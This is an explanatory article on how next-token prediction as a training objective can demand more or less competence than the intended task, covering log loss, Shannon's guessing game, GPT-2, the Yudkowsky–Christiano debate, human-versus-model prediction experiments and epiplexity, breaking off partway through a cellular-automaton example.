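# When a training objective demands more competence than the intended task

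## Training objectives, intended tasks and the competence each requires

Training adjusts a machine-learning model's parameters, the numbers inside it, in many small steps. Each step nudges a chosen quantity, the training objective, up or down, so the system gets better at whatever that quantity measures. The intended task is what the developers want the finished system to do, such as writing like a competent person. Often nobody knows how to express that task as a quantity, because there is no formula for good prose or sound advice. Developers then optimise a substitute quantity, called a proxy objective. Competence is the ability to get right answers across a range of cases, whether or not the system shows that ability by default. Doing well on the proxy may require less competence than the intended task, or more.

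For language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, the usual proxy is next-token prediction. The model has to give high probability to the next piece of a text, given everything before it. *NITP* (2026), which proposes an addition to this objective, still describes it as the dominant one for pre-training, the first and largest stage of building a language model.

### Why developers train on a proxy

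The direct way to teach a model a task is to collect examples of the task done well and train the model to copy them. This works, but somebody has to make the examples. CoQA, a test of reading comprehension, has more than 127,000 question-and-answer pairs that people collected by hand, and they teach only one skill. Radford, Wu and colleagues (2019) introduced OpenAI's model GPT-2 in *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners*. They noted that the most ambitious attempts to train a single model on many language tasks had used 10 and 17 pairs of dataset and objective, and they suspected that broad ability might take hundreds or thousands.

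Ordinary text has no such bottleneck, because when a model predicts the next word, the text already contains the answer. Training in which the data supply their own answers is called self-supervision. As Wang (2026) points out in *Learning Representations through Token Prediction*, it needs no human annotation, so developers can run it on enormous collections of raw text. Another form of self-supervision is masked prediction, in which the model fills a gap using the words on both sides.

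Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), in *The Persona Selection Model*, grant that developers do not ultimately want a predictor. Developers train one anyway because accurate prediction requires factual knowledge, logical reasoning and a good deal of common sense, which they do want. Low cost alone can't explain the choice, since many inexpensive objectives would teach a model nothing useful. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, goes further and holds that the many techniques of modern AI mostly harness intelligence that comes from one simple process, training a predictor on a very large body of data.

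### How log loss scores a prediction

A token is a chunk of text, typically a word or part of one. In *AI and humanity's long conversation*, the mathematician Geordie Williamson (2026) splits "I've never tickled an echidna!" into ten tokens, including "tick" and "led" for "tickled". When Williamson wrote, a Google search found no page containing the phrase "tickled an echidna". A table that counts which words have followed which predicts poorly, even if it covers the whole web, because people still produce short, sensible phrases that nobody has written before. Current language models instead use a transformer, a type of neural network that reads the tokens so far and assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. Training compares those probabilities with the token that actually came next, then adjusts the parameters slightly to make that token more likely.

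The score is log loss, also known as cross-entropy. The loss on each token is −log₂ *p* bits, where *p* is the probability the model gave that token when predicting it. Log loss is the average of these values over the text, and a lower average is better.

- If the model gave the true word a probability of 1/2, the cost is −log₂(1/2) = 1 bit.
- If it gave the true word 1/8, the cost is −log₂(1/8) = 3 bits.

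The log loss over those two words is 2 bits. Each halving of the probability given to the right word adds one bit, so a probability of 1 gives zero loss and a probability near zero gives a very large loss. Some researchers prefer perplexity, which here is 2² = 4, meaning that the model was on average as unsure as if it were choosing among four equally likely words. Greene (2026), in *Compression and Intelligence*, explains that −log₂ *p* is the least storage, in bits, that the token needs if whoever unpacks the file has the same predictor, which is why people in the field use "predictor" and "compressor" almost interchangeably.

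A model minimizes its expected loss under this rule by reporting the true probabilities. If two words are equally likely to come next, a model that gives each a probability of 1/2 has a loss of 1 bit every time. A model that gives one word 0.9 and the other 0.1 has a loss of about 0.15 bits when the first word comes next and 3.3 bits when the second does, or 1.7 bits on average. Even a model that reports the true probabilities has some loss, because some of what people write is unpredictable from what came before. Wang states this mathematically by showing that the expected loss is, up to a constant that does not depend on the model, a measure of how far the model's probabilities are from the true ones.

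A model can lower its log loss with any knowledge that makes the next word less surprising. Marks and colleagues use the example of a text that poses the problem 347 × 28 and then begins a worked solution. The answer is 9716. A predictor that knows only that digits are coming, and treats all ten as equally likely, has a loss of 3.3 bits on each of the four digits, or about 13 bits in total, while one that can multiply has almost no loss on them.

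Williamson compares two passages. The first, about a monkey called Genius, opens a 1909 book on algebra, and a reader can only make reasonable guesses at its missing word. The second comes from a proof in a graduate textbook on algebraic geometry, and its missing token is the name of a point. Anyone used to mathematical prose can see that some point belongs there, but identifying it with near certainty requires knowing some geometry and having read the previous page. Williamson concludes that a system very good at prediction must have "some sort of understanding", which is a little stronger than the example allows. The example shows that understanding lowers the loss. It is hard to think of a substitute for understanding when predicting this token, but a simpler rule might do nearly as well on much other text.

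### Base models, post-training and auxiliary losses

Pre-training a frontier model takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026). It produces a base model, which only continues texts and is awkward to use. Williamson roughly describes the base model as a slightly lossy compression of the internet, as likely to insult people or talk gibberish as the corresponding part of the internet. Post-training then shapes how the model behaves, partly with further examples and partly with reinforcement learning, in which the model produces answers and training strengthens whatever led to the high-scoring ones.

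It is less clear how much competence this second stage adds. *Tracing LLM Behavior to the Training Data with Empirical Next-Token Distributions* (2026), citing Yue et al. (2025), holds that many of the final model's abilities date from pre-training, and that common post-training methods mainly raise the chance of a useful answer on the first try. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) says that reinforcement learning *teaches* models to solve science problems and write code. As Anthropic's chief science officer, Kaplan presumably knows what the company's training does. The disagreement may be partly about wording, though. If a base model solves a problem once in fifty attempts and the post-trained model solves it every time, a user who tries each model once will say that post-training taught the model to solve it, while a researcher who samples fifty answers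 will say that the base model already could.

Developers can also change the first stage by adding an auxiliary loss, an extra objective trained alongside the main one to improve what the model learns. In multi-token prediction, for example, the model predicts several upcoming tokens at once. *Efficient Pre-Training with Token Superposition* (2026) reports that this method has been used in major training runs and sometimes helps models learn more from the same data, but that it does little for smaller models.

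### Two ways a proxy can miss its task

A proxy objective may require less competence than the intended task. Radford and colleagues found that when GPT-2 was asked about a document, it often answered "who" questions with a name from the text. If the document mentions only one person, that rule scores as well as reading does. Researchers call a rule like this a shortcut because it does well on the data without the ability that the objective was supposed to require.

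A proxy objective can also require more competence than the intended task. Someone continuing a half-finished story can write any good sentence, but a predictor has to put its probability on the sentence that this particular author wrote. It therefore gains from knowing the author's habits, the slang of the period and how often the author misspells "necessary", none of which the writing task requires. The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky has argued more generally that predicting a text can be harder than writing it.

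Next-token prediction can require more competence than the intended task on some tokens of a page and less on others. It therefore makes little sense to ask how much competence the objective requires without specifying the text and how low the loss must be.

### Four questions about a predictor

A claim about the best possible predictor is easily mistaken for a claim about an actual model. Separating four questions prevents most of this confusion: what the objective's optimum requires, what training actually rewards, what a given model has learned, and what it shows in use.

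Suppose a theatre wants an understudy who could take over a part in a long-running play. Every night she sits in the wings, and before each of her colleague's lines she writes down probabilities for what he will say. The theatre scores her predictions by log loss. The colleague mostly follows the script, but he improvises and forgets things, and in the second act he plays a real game of chess on stage, calling out his moves.

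To predict the actor as well as possible, the understudy would need to know the script, his pattern of lapses, and enough chess to tell which moves a player of his strength would choose. She needs only the script to take over the part. If he picks one of six insults by rolling a die, she can't predict which one, and her average loss on that choice is at least log₂ 6, or about 2.6 bits, however hard she studies.

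Training rewards her average performance over all the lines. A speech that he gives every night counts hundreds of times, and a remark that he makes once a season hardly counts. With limited hours to study, she would learn the script first and the chess last, if ever. Training can also teach a language model features that don't help it predict the very next token. *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors* (2026) starts from the observation that transformers learn such features, and attributes this partly to the way errors on later tokens help shape what the model computes at earlier positions.

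An actor's score for getting her lines right doesn't by itself show what she has learned. She may know the part, or she may be sitting where she can hear the prompter whisper each line. For an AI model, the corresponding question is often whether it contains a world model, an internal representation of the state and rules of the process that produced its data, and knowing the training objective doesn't answer that. Astral Codex Ten's *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species* compares training to evolution, which selected humans for reproducing, though nobody thinks about reproduction while doing a sum. A child may learn to add partly because only addition predicts the teacher's next word after "three plus three is". The analogy shows that "trained to predict" doesn't imply "merely predicts", but researchers still have to examine a particular model to find out what it has inside.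 The same essay describes how a team at Anthropic studied the way Claude predicts where a line of text will break. They found that the model tracks its position in the line along helix-shaped curves in a six-dimensional space, and compares quantities by rotating them.

An understudy who has spent months predicting a colleague's mistakes may well reproduce them when he falls ill and she takes his place, including the ones she knows how to correct. A director who tells her to avoid the mistakes could get a better performance that same evening, with no further training. Similar efforts to get better performance from AI models are called elicitation, and they can use prompting, tools or further training. The elicitation gap is the difference between what a model does by default and the best that anyone can get it to do.

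### From Shannon's guessing game to GPT-2

In *Prediction and Entropy of Printed English* (1951), the mathematician Claude Shannon had people guess an unfamiliar passage one letter at a time, telling them the right letter after each miss. In one typical run, the guesser got 89 of 129 characters right, counting spaces, and missed mostly at the beginnings of words and syllables. In another version, people kept guessing until they got each letter right, and Shannon used the number of guesses to calculate bounds on how unpredictable English is. With about 100 letters of context, each further letter carries between 0.6 and 1.3 bits, compared with nearly 4.8 if the 26 letters and the space were all equally likely.

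Shannon explained that anyone who speaks a language has, implicitly, "an enormous knowledge of the statistics of the language". His subjects had acquired this knowledge by talking and reading, and they used it to guess the letters in a text.

Scheibner, Smith and Bialek (2025) observe in *Large language models and the entropy of English* that this game is now essentially the training objective of language models. They replayed it with four models and far more context. Shannon had thought that the benefit of extra context levels off at around 100 letters. On general web text, they found that the prediction loss per character was still falling at about 10,000, so something several pages back can still help with the next letter, though for poems the benefit seemed to level off. When they trained a model themselves, the gains from nearby text came faster than those from distant text. *Entropy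 of Ukrainian* (2026), which repeated Shannon's experiment in that language, found that modern models also play the game significantly better than people do. People can therefore write fluently without predicting text as well as these models.

Shannon's subjects used their knowledge of language to predict text. In 2019, Radford and colleagues asked whether training a model to predict text would produce abilities useful for other tasks. They trained GPT-2, which had 1.5 billion parameters, on about 8 million web pages that Reddit users had linked to, then tested it on standard language tasks without further training. In theory, if a text contains a question followed by its answer, a perfect predictor of the text must also predict the answer perfectly. That argument covers only perfect predictors, but in small preliminary experiments, large enough models did learn several tasks this way, though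 much more slowly than with direct supervision.

The results were uneven. GPT-2 scored 55 on CoQA, where people score 89, and matched or beat three of four earlier systems trained on the 127,000 examples. It answered 4.1% of a set of factual questions correctly, while the smallest model in the study stayed below 1%. Translating French into English, it scored 11.5 on BLEU, a measure of overlap with human translations, against 33.5 for the best system that had learned without paired translations. But the researchers had deliberately filtered out pages in other languages, and only about 10 megabytes of French remained, some of it in sentences where the writer quotes a French phrase and then gives its meaning. GPT-2's training text therefore included examples of translation, although nobody had set it that task.

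Summaries were the weakest case. To get one, the researchers put "TL;DR:" after a news article, an online abbreviation for "too long; didn't read" that people often follow with a summary. The output barely beat three sentences picked at random from the article. Without "TL;DR:", the score fell from 21.4 to 15.0 with the same articles and parameters.

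## Why predicting a text can be harder than writing it

GPT-2 learned question answering and a little translation from pages that people had written. Yudkowsky (2023), in *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators*, argued that the training objective does not limit a model to the abilities of the people who wrote its training text. The post, published in April, a few weeks after OpenAI released GPT-4, opens with a thought experiment in which someone in a box has to predict the next word of every text on the internet. Yudkowsky asks whether the task stops getting harder at the level of the cleverest person who wrote any of that text.

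Yudkowsky thinks predicting a text can be harder than writing it, because the writer and the predictor start with different information. A writer has often measured something, looked it up, or decided it, while the predictor has to infer it from the words so far.

### Texts that are easy to write and hard to predict

Suppose a web page lists products of two prime numbers, each followed by its factors. To write a line, someone picks two primes and multiplies them. The predictor sees the product first and has to find the factors, which for large primes is vastly harder than multiplying. Another of Yudkowsky's examples uses a hash function, which turns any text into a string of random-looking characters. Cryptographers design these functions so that nobody can recover the text from the string. A short script could fill a page with hashes, each followed by its original text, but predicting those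 texts would require breaking the function. Both examples depend on the order of the items. If the page gave the factors before the product, the predictor would only need to multiply.

Few web pages look like this, but some ordinary writing has the same structure. Scientists writing a results section report what their instruments showed, while a predictor who has read only the methods section has to know how the experiment will turn out. AGI Friday's *The Limits of Next-Token Predictors Have Been Greatly Exaggerated*, a 2026 newsletter piece, gives a medical example that it credits to Yudkowsky and Soares. Doctors keep case histories of a new disease they don't understand. A bat farmer comes in with a cough and later develops a fever, and the doctor writes that down. To predict the fever, a model would benefit from a theory of the disease. In the newsletter's view, the network will eventually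 build one as its predictions improve. That may be right, but "cough" and "fever" also often appear together in medical writing, and learning that association alone gives a model much of the benefit.

*OpenAI Chief Scientist Dr Ilya Sutskever* (2023) transcribes a conversation in which Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, gave Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, the example of a detective novel with a complicated plot. On the last page, the detective gathers everyone and is about to name the culprit, and the task is to predict the name. If there are eight suspects, a reader with no idea who did it has a prediction loss of 3 bits, while a reader who has solved the case has a loss close to zero. The author chose the murderer and then planted the clues, so never had to solve the case. Sutskever argued that predicting such words more accurately requires understanding the book better.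 His argument is persuasive for this word, though someone who has read many detective novels may predict the name fairly well without solving the case, by picking whoever seemed least likely.

Yudkowsky also distinguishes making errors from predicting them. Suppose an author misspells "necessary" three times in ten, without effort and without knowing the rate. A predictor based only on that rate does best by giving the misspelling a probability of 0.3, and loses 0.88 bits on average each time the word comes up. If it instead gives the misspelling a probability of 0.01, as would suit a careful speller, it loses 2 bits on average. To get below 0.88, a predictor would have to identify when the author is likely to slip, perhaps from signs of haste earlier in the paragraph, but it wouldn't have to be a bad speller itself.

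Predicting a text can also be harder because the model has less time than the writer. People spend hours on a text that GPT-4 has to predict one token at a time, and Yudkowsky guesses that it can do only around 200 sequential steps of computation for each token. Theorists have formally studied prediction with limited computing power, and this limit changes what a model can learn.

Yudkowsky contrasts this with training that requires only realistic output. In a generative adversarial network, or GAN, one network produces samples and a second is trained to distinguish them from real ones. A generator that has to produce a realistic list of factored numbers can choose its own primes, as the human writer did. Yudkowsky concludes that GPTs face a much harder task than GANs.

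The alignment researcher Paul Christiano, replying to the post, doubted that comparison. A generator that has to continue a text someone else began no longer gets to choose the subject. Given a hash, it must find the original text if a second network can compute hashes and check its answer. Christiano considers this task even harder than prediction. One reason might be that a predictor that can't reverse the hash can still limit its loss by spreading its probability over many candidates, while a generator has to give a single answer, which the second network can detect if it is wrong. So the writer's advantage in the prime and hash examples comes from the freedom to choose what to write about, which a chatbot also lacks when it has to answer somebody else's question.

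### How much training would reward factoring

The list of primes shows that the objective can require a remarkable ability, but not how strongly training would reward it. That reward is easy to calculate when the primes are small. About 38,600 primes are exactly 20 bits long, meaning they lie between 524,288 and 1,048,576. Suppose each line of the list gives the product of two of these primes, then the smaller prime, then the larger.

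The writer multiplies two randomly chosen primes once. No predictor can predict the product, because the primes are random. A predictor that can factor the product loses nothing on the smaller prime, while one that can't, and treats all 38,600 primes as equally likely, loses log₂ 38,600, or about 15.2 bits. Using the size of the product to rule out some primes would reduce that loss by a bit or two. Dividing the product by the smaller prime then gives the larger one.

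Fifteen bits is a large saving on a single line. But suppose that such a line occurs once per billion tokens of training text. The gain from learning to factor is then

15.2 / 10⁹ ≈ 1.5 × 10⁻⁸ bits per token.

For a model whose loss is 3 bits per token, that is an improvement of one part in 200 million. A model that cuts its loss by a hundredth of a bit on a word that makes up one token in a hundred improves by 10⁻⁴ bits per token, over 6,000 times as much. A model with limited capacity will therefore learn a great many facts about common words before factoring becomes the better use of that capacity. The objective demands the ability to factor, in the sense that no predictor can reach the lowest possible loss without it, but training hardly rewards it.

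Christiano made a similar point with a game of rock paper scissors in which one player sees the other's move in advance, encrypted with RSA, a scheme that relies on factoring being hard. Playing this game perfectly requires breaking the encryption, so in one sense it is harder than proving Fermat's Last Theorem. But if a system trained on this game wins a third of the time, as it would by choosing at random, we can't infer anything about its capability from the difficulty of perfect play. Training also gives the system little opportunity to improve gradually, because understanding the encryption slightly better wins no extra games.

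Training is more likely to teach the skills needed to predict detective novels. A model that can rule out two of the eight suspects has a lower loss when predicting the culprit's name than one that can't. The skills involved, such as keeping track of who knew what and noticing a lie, also help predict most fiction and a good deal of journalism. Training can therefore reward each small improvement in these skills, and has many opportunities to do so.

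The rewards also depend on the training text, which developers choose. If they added enough factoring that one of these lines appeared every thousand tokens, the gain would be 0.015 bits per token, a million times more, with the same objective.

### Harder than what?

Yudkowsky ends his post with a bolder claim than his examples require. He calls it a "naked mathematical truth" that the task of a GPT is "harder than being an actual human". Much of the criticism was about this sentence.

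One critic called the claim that predicting text is harder than being human a type error. Predicting text is a task, whereas being human is more like a level of ability, and it isn't clear how one could be harder than the other. If being human counts as a task, there is no limit to how much ability it can demand either. Part of what a brain does is predict what its senses will report next. Astral Codex Ten describes predictive coding, a neuroscience theory that the brain learns by constantly making such predictions and correcting itself, and calls this a very close, though not exact, analogue of next-token prediction. To predict their sensory input perfectly, a person would have to understand everything that could ever affect the senses. The critic gave the example of a friend who needed a predictive model of particle collisions to work on the data behind the discovery of the Higgs boson.

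Setting a required score for each task doesn't make the comparison much easier. GPT-4 could predict text better than any person can, but it couldn't live a human life. This doesn't place either above the other, just as storing a 50,000-digit number doesn't place a phone above its owner. Christiano added that matching GPT-4's loss on text is probably much easier than matching human performance at what humans do.

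Defenders of the post replied that the critic had misread it, and that it claims the objective keeps rewarding improvement after a model reaches human ability. One noted that this is true of practically any task, including chess and calculating digits of pi, but that many people get it wrong. Yudkowsky confirmed this reading and said he was arguing against the belief that a system trained to imitate human text can't become smarter than the text. The critic accepted this broader claim but still objected to the sentence.

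Read this way, the argument succeeds in removing one reason to expect a ceiling, but it leaves open whether any particular model gets past human level or stops well short of it. The critic pointed out that some people try to predict winning lottery numbers, and that we learn little about them from the fact that the task is impossible. The same complaint applies to Yudkowsky's own last example, in which someone makes up nonsense words and a sufficiently powerful mind, having read everything that person ever posted, gives a 20% probability to the next word being "mongo". It would be foolish to devote much of a predictor's finite resources to this.

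Yudkowsky also infers that it would be surprising if GPTs ended up thinking as humans do. One commenter observed that this inference depends on whether the two tasks are different, and hardly at all on which is harder. That seems right, and it means the conclusion doesn't depend on the disputed sentence.

In the interview *Ilya Sutskever*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel suggested that next-token prediction might only ever match human performance. Sutskever replied that a good enough model could be asked what a person of great insight and wisdom would do, and could extrapolate from what it knows about ordinary people, even if no such person exists. This argument is more speculative than Yudkowsky's. Training corrects a model's predictions against real text, and an imaginary person hasn't written any, so the loss doesn't directly measure how good the extrapolation is.

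### Thinking in order to predict people, or via predicting them

Christiano agreed with Yudkowsky that GPTs are best thought of as predictors, and that in the limit they would become much smarter than people. But the loss function doesn't determine how a model does its most useful thinking. The model might think *in order to* predict people, working things out for itself to guess their next words, or it might think *via* predicting people, reaching useful conclusions by reproducing the reasoning that a person would write down.

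Suppose somebody wants to forecast how a news story will turn out. They could have the model predict the outcome directly, or have it predict the words of a person reasoning through the question step by step and use that person's conclusion as the forecast. If the second forecast is better, then some of the model's ability comes from copying the steps people take when they reason. Those steps lead the model to correct conclusions for the same reason they work for people.

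Christiano expected direct forecasting and imitated reasoning each to be better in some ways. A direct forecast can draw on much that a model has learned about how news stories go and that no person could put into words. Christiano thought imitated reasoning was the most useful way to apply models to most economically valuable work. A perfect predictor would hardly need the imitated steps, but he expected AI to transform the world well before anyone built a nearly perfect one, so researchers would have to find out by experiment which method works better.

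If a model mostly reasons by reproducing human steps, its training text limits it more than Yudkowsky's argument suggests, at least until something else in its training improves on those steps. A commenter on Yudkowsky's post wrote in 2024 that the whole debate was becoming academic because developers were adding synthetic data and reinforcement learning. That is fair for finished products, but later training still starts from whatever the model learned through prediction.

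### Causes that never reach the page

Sutskever told Huang that text is a projection of the world, and that a network which predicts text well learns more and more about the world behind it. This sometimes works even for visual facts. Networks trained without images can learn that red is more like orange than like blue, which Sutskever attributes to visual information slowly leaking into what people write. But a projection leaves things out, and what someone writes next depends on facts, intentions and circumstances that may have left no trace in the text so far.

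Corielli (2026), in *The Need for an External Observer*, shows a consequence of this in a very small model. Two hidden sources generate a sequence of 0s and 1s, with occasional switches from one source to the other. One source strictly alternates between the digits, and the other flips a fair coin. The predictor receives only the digits.

Suppose the digits have been alternating for a while, and the predictor correctly assigns a 90% probability to the alternating source being in control. It then gives the next alternation a probability of 0.9 + 0.1 × 1/2 = 0.95. If the coin is in fact in control, the true probability is 0.5, and the predictor's average loss is 2.2 bits rather than the 0.29 bits implied by its own probabilities. A larger network or more training wouldn't help, because the predictor's probabilities are already the best possible over all the sequences that look like this one.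 The text doesn't contain enough information to reveal which source is in control, and Corielli calls the resulting shortfall a sufficiency gap.

Evidence from outside the text can narrow the gap. Suppose a search tool or a human reviewer reports which source is in control and is right with probability γ. A report of "coin" makes the coin the likelier source only if γ is above 0.9, the probability that the predictor had given the alternating source based on the text alone. If γ is 0.8, the predictor still gives the alternating source a 69% probability after that report. This assumes that the model has learned to treat the report as evidence, which it may not have.

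Greater competence lowers a predictor's loss only as far as the text so far contains evidence about what follows. This limit on Yudkowsky's argument does not depend on human ability. When a text gives a product followed by its prime factors, the product determines the factors, so a competent enough predictor can reduce its loss on them to zero. The clues in a fair detective novel nearly determine who the murderer is. How well a predictor can anticipate the results of an experiment depends on how much earlier science already implies about them. If nothing in the text bears on which nonsense word comes next, no amount of intelligence will help predict it.

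### People against models at predicting text

If writing and predicting are different skills, we should be able to find someone who is better at one and worse at the other. Shlegeris, Roger and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models Are Better Than Humans at Next-token Prediction*, tested this by giving people and models the same prediction task on passages from OpenWebText, a collection of web pages. They rejected an earlier claim that people were well ahead, with a perplexity of about 12 against 20.5 for GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, because the human figure came from a curve fitted to much weaker models and extended far beyond the data.

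In the first experiment, 60 people worked through random passages on a website. At each point they guessed the single most likely next token, then saw the right answer. They made 18,530 guesses in all and were right 29% of the time. GPT-3 was right 56% of the time on the same dataset, and GPT-Neo-125M, a model with only 125 million parameters, beat every participant. Practice didn't seem to help much. Seven people made more than 500 guesses each, which took about five hours, and scored between 26% and 32%.

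Training, however, scores a model on the probabilities it assigns, and nobody can write down probabilities for 50,000 possible tokens. The second experiment therefore used comparisons. Each of the 54 participants saw the beginning of a passage and two candidate tokens, the true one and one that GPT-2 small had generated, and chose one of eleven percentages for how likely the first was to be right. Each percentage gives the ratio of the two tokens' probabilities, and enough of these ratios determine the probability of the true token. If only three words are possible, and a person finds the second as likely as the true one and the third half as likely, the person's probability for the true word is 1/(1 + 1 + 0.5) = 0.4. With a real vocabulary, the researchers used a sample of candidates for each passage and corrected for how they had chosen it.

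By this measure too, people did worse than GPT-2 small, which has 117 million parameters. The estimate is rough because it rests on 1,640 comparisons over 120 passages, some participants found the scoring hard to understand, and log loss penalizes people who are bad at expressing confidence as a percentage, as most are. Shlegeris and colleagues say they have no good way to measure human perplexity precisely. The first experiment is more convincing because participants only had to give their best guess.

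The comparison may have been unfair to people, because tokens are an unnatural unit for them and they don't know where a model's vocabulary splits a word. When the researchers kept only tokens that were whole words, 62% of the total, the gap shrank considerably, though they couldn't tell whether the splitting explained this. A critic argued that the two sides had done different tasks. The models received tokens directly, while people had to read a screen, turn a feeling about the next word into a conscious guess and enter it. The brain may predict language far better than a person can report, and a good proofreader might score terribly on the website. Another commenter replied that nobody minds that a calculator gets its numbers without having to read them. That is reasonable if the question is what a machine can do, but it doesn't address the point about the brain. The experiments measure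 how well people can predict text deliberately, not how well their brains predict it while they read.

Even so, the result fits Yudkowsky's distinction. People wrote more coherent text than GPT-2 but were worse at prediction. Shlegeris and colleagues explain that a writer needs only one reasonable continuation, while a predictor has to weigh all the plausible ones and benefits from capturing details whose absence no reader would notice.

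This result is less encouraging for anyone who hopes to infer intelligence from prediction. A model with 125 million parameters can't have beaten all those people by reasoning better. It probably knew how common thousands of names and stock phrases are, which slightly improves predictions on almost every line. *The pitfalls of next-token prediction* (2024) makes the related point, about the same experiments, that a model can be better than people at predicting the next token and still be poor at planning.

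## What a predictor with limited computing power has to learn

A model minimises its expected log loss by reporting the true probabilities, and this seems to limit what prediction can teach it. Averaged over everything that a source might write, the loss is the sum of two terms:

loss = *H*(*p*) + *D*(*p* ‖ *q*)

Here *p* is the source's distribution over texts and *q* is the model's. The source's entropy, *H*(*p*), is the loss the model would have if *q* equaled *p*. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, *D*(*p* ‖ *q*), is the extra loss that results when *q* differs from *p*.

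Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026) argue in *From Entropy to Epiplexity* that a predictor with limited computing power can learn more than is in the process that made its data. People often infer that it can't. They reason that if a simple program wrote the data, a more complicated model would gain nothing, because the program already has the right distribution. If people wrote the data, they expect the model to become at best as capable as people.

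The formula defines the best probabilities but doesn't give a way to calculate them. A program that writes data only has to produce one example at a time, while a predictor has to work out how probable each continuation is. With unlimited computing power, the predictor can run the writing program with every possible setting of its random choices, keep the runs that match the text so far, and count what comes next. This takes only a few more lines of code. For a list of products of 20-bit primes, the search means trying about 38,600 primes, which is easy, but there are far more 1,000-bit primes than atoms in the universe. A predictor without enough computing power for this search needs another method, which may take a much longer program than the one that wrote the data.

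The argument extends beyond next-token prediction. Finzi and colleagues expect the same of any model trained to maximise the probability it gives to real examples, because such a model has to evaluate examples it didn't choose.

### Separating structure from apparent randomness

Cryptographers conjecture that one-way functions exist. A computer can evaluate such a function quickly, but no efficient algorithm can reverse it more than a negligible fraction of the time. Cryptographers can use a one-way function to build a pseudorandom generator, which stretches a short random seed into a long string that no efficient test can distinguish from coin flips.

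Suppose a generator stretches a random 256-bit seed into a string of a million bits. The string's Shannon entropy is only 256 bits, because the seed determines the whole string. But an efficient predictor without the seed can do no better than guess, so its total log loss is about a million bits. Whether the string counts as random therefore depends on the predictor.

Finzi and colleagues build this dependence into their definitions. Imagine sending someone a dataset *X* in two parts, first a program *P* that assigns probabilities to possible datasets, and then the data, encoded with those probabilities. The program costs its own length, |*P*| bits. The data cost log₂ 1/*P*(*X*) bits, which is the program's total log loss. Among all programs that run within *T* steps, let *P*\* be the one that minimises the expected total,

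|*P*| + E[log₂ 1/*P*(*X*)].

The two parts of that minimum then get separate names:

- Epiplexity, *S*_T(*X*) = |*P*\*|, is the length of the best affordable program. It measures how much structure is worth learning at that computing budget.
- Time-bounded entropy, *H*_T(*X*) = E[log₂ 1/*P*\*(*X*)], is the loss that remains. It measures how random the data look to that program.

Suppose a fact about chess openings takes 10,000 bits to write down and saves a thousandth of a bit per token. The best program leaves it out for a dataset of a million tokens, where it saves only 1,000 bits, but includes it for a dataset of a billion tokens, where it saves a million. This is why larger datasets usually have higher epiplexity.

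A million coin flips have high time-bounded entropy and almost no epiplexity, because the best program gives every outcome the same probability. The string 010101… has very little of either. Finzi and colleagues prove that the output of a secure pseudorandom generator also has nearly maximal time-bounded entropy and almost no epiplexity. A task can therefore be so hard that a limited predictor learns nothing from it. If the primes in a list are large enough, the best program the predictor can run treats the factors as random, so the predictor doesn't learn to factor.

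Proving that any data have high epiplexity is harder. Assuming that one-way functions exist, the researchers show that for some data, epiplexity grows at least as fast as the logarithm of the data's length. That growth is very slow, since the base-2 logarithm of a billion is only about 30. The proof also doesn't identify any such data. The evidence for larger amounts comes from experiments.

### Estimating structure from a loss curve

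Nobody can search through all programs. Finzi and colleagues instead train neural networks of various sizes on various amounts of data, and look for the shortest two-part description within a computing budget. Storing every parameter would greatly overstate what a large network has learned from a little data, so they estimate its description length from the training run:

*S* ≈ Σᵢ (loss on example *i* just before training on it − the final model's loss on example *i*)

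The estimate is the area under the loss curve and above its final level. If a model's loss falls steadily from 4 bits per token to 2 over the first million tokens and then stays flat, the area is a triangle of ½ × 2 × 1,000,000 = 1 million bits. If the same fall takes only a thousand tokens, the estimate is 1,000 bits. On coin flips the loss never falls, so the estimate is zero.

The estimate is convenient but not rigorous. It subtracts one upper bound from another, which doesn't bound the difference, and a program of that length may not be able to reproduce the model within the time limit. A more careful method, requential coding, trains a "student" model on samples that a "teacher" model selects from the student's own distribution. It counts only the bits needed to record the teacher's selections, which are few when the two models make similar predictions. The loss-curve estimate is typically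 several times larger, though the two methods gave similar rankings on the datasets in the study.

*Requential Coding* (Qiu, Finzi and colleagues, 2026) points out that even the careful method counts information that a model learns early and later forgets. *Compositional Objectives* (2026) analyses an approximation to epiplexity that can be used as a training objective.

### A hidden bit, worked by hand

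Many of the experiments use elementary cellular automata, because very short programs can generate the data. Each automaton is a row of cells, each 0 or 1. At every step, each cell gets a new value that depends only on its current value and those of its two neighbours. These three cells can have eight combinations of values, and a rule assigns a 0 or 1 to each combination, so there are 2⁸ = 256 rules.

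Under Rule 30, a cell's new value is

left XOR (centre OR right),

where OR gives 1 if at least one of its inputs is 1, and XOR gives 1 if exactly one is.

A program picks five random bits, arranged in a ring so that the last cell is the left neighbour of the first, and applies Rule 30 once. It then outputs the starting row with the first bit erased, followed by the new row. If the starting row reads ? 1 0 1 0, there are only two possible new rows.

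| Erased bit | Full starting row | New row |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 1 0 1 0 | 1 1 0 1 1 |
| 1 | 1 1 0 1 0 | 1 0 0 1 0 |

A predictor goes through the new row from left to right. The first cell is 1 whatever the erased bit was, so it adds no loss. The second is equally likely to be 1 or 0, and adds 1 bit of loss. The third and fourth cells are the same in both possible rows, so they add none. The fifth again depends on the erased bit, but the predictor has already seen the second cell, and a 1 there means that the erased bit was 0. A predictor that works this out has no loss on the fifth cell and a total loss of 1 bit, while one that applies Rule 30 correctly but never reasons backwards loses another bit there, for a total of 2.

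The program that generated the data doesn't have to work backwards to the erased bit either, because it has that bit from the start. A predictor must make this inference to reach the lowest possible loss, even though it is not part of the program. Naming the murderer in a detective novel requires the same kind of inference.

### Recovering what the generator left out

Finzi and colleagues ran a larger version of this problem with 32 cells and four steps of Rule 30. They hid the first *h* cells, with *h* from 0 to 5, and scored a small transformer only on the final row. Its loss settled at *h* bits per row, which is the lowest possible if each of the 2^*h* ways to fill in the hidden cells leads to a different final row.

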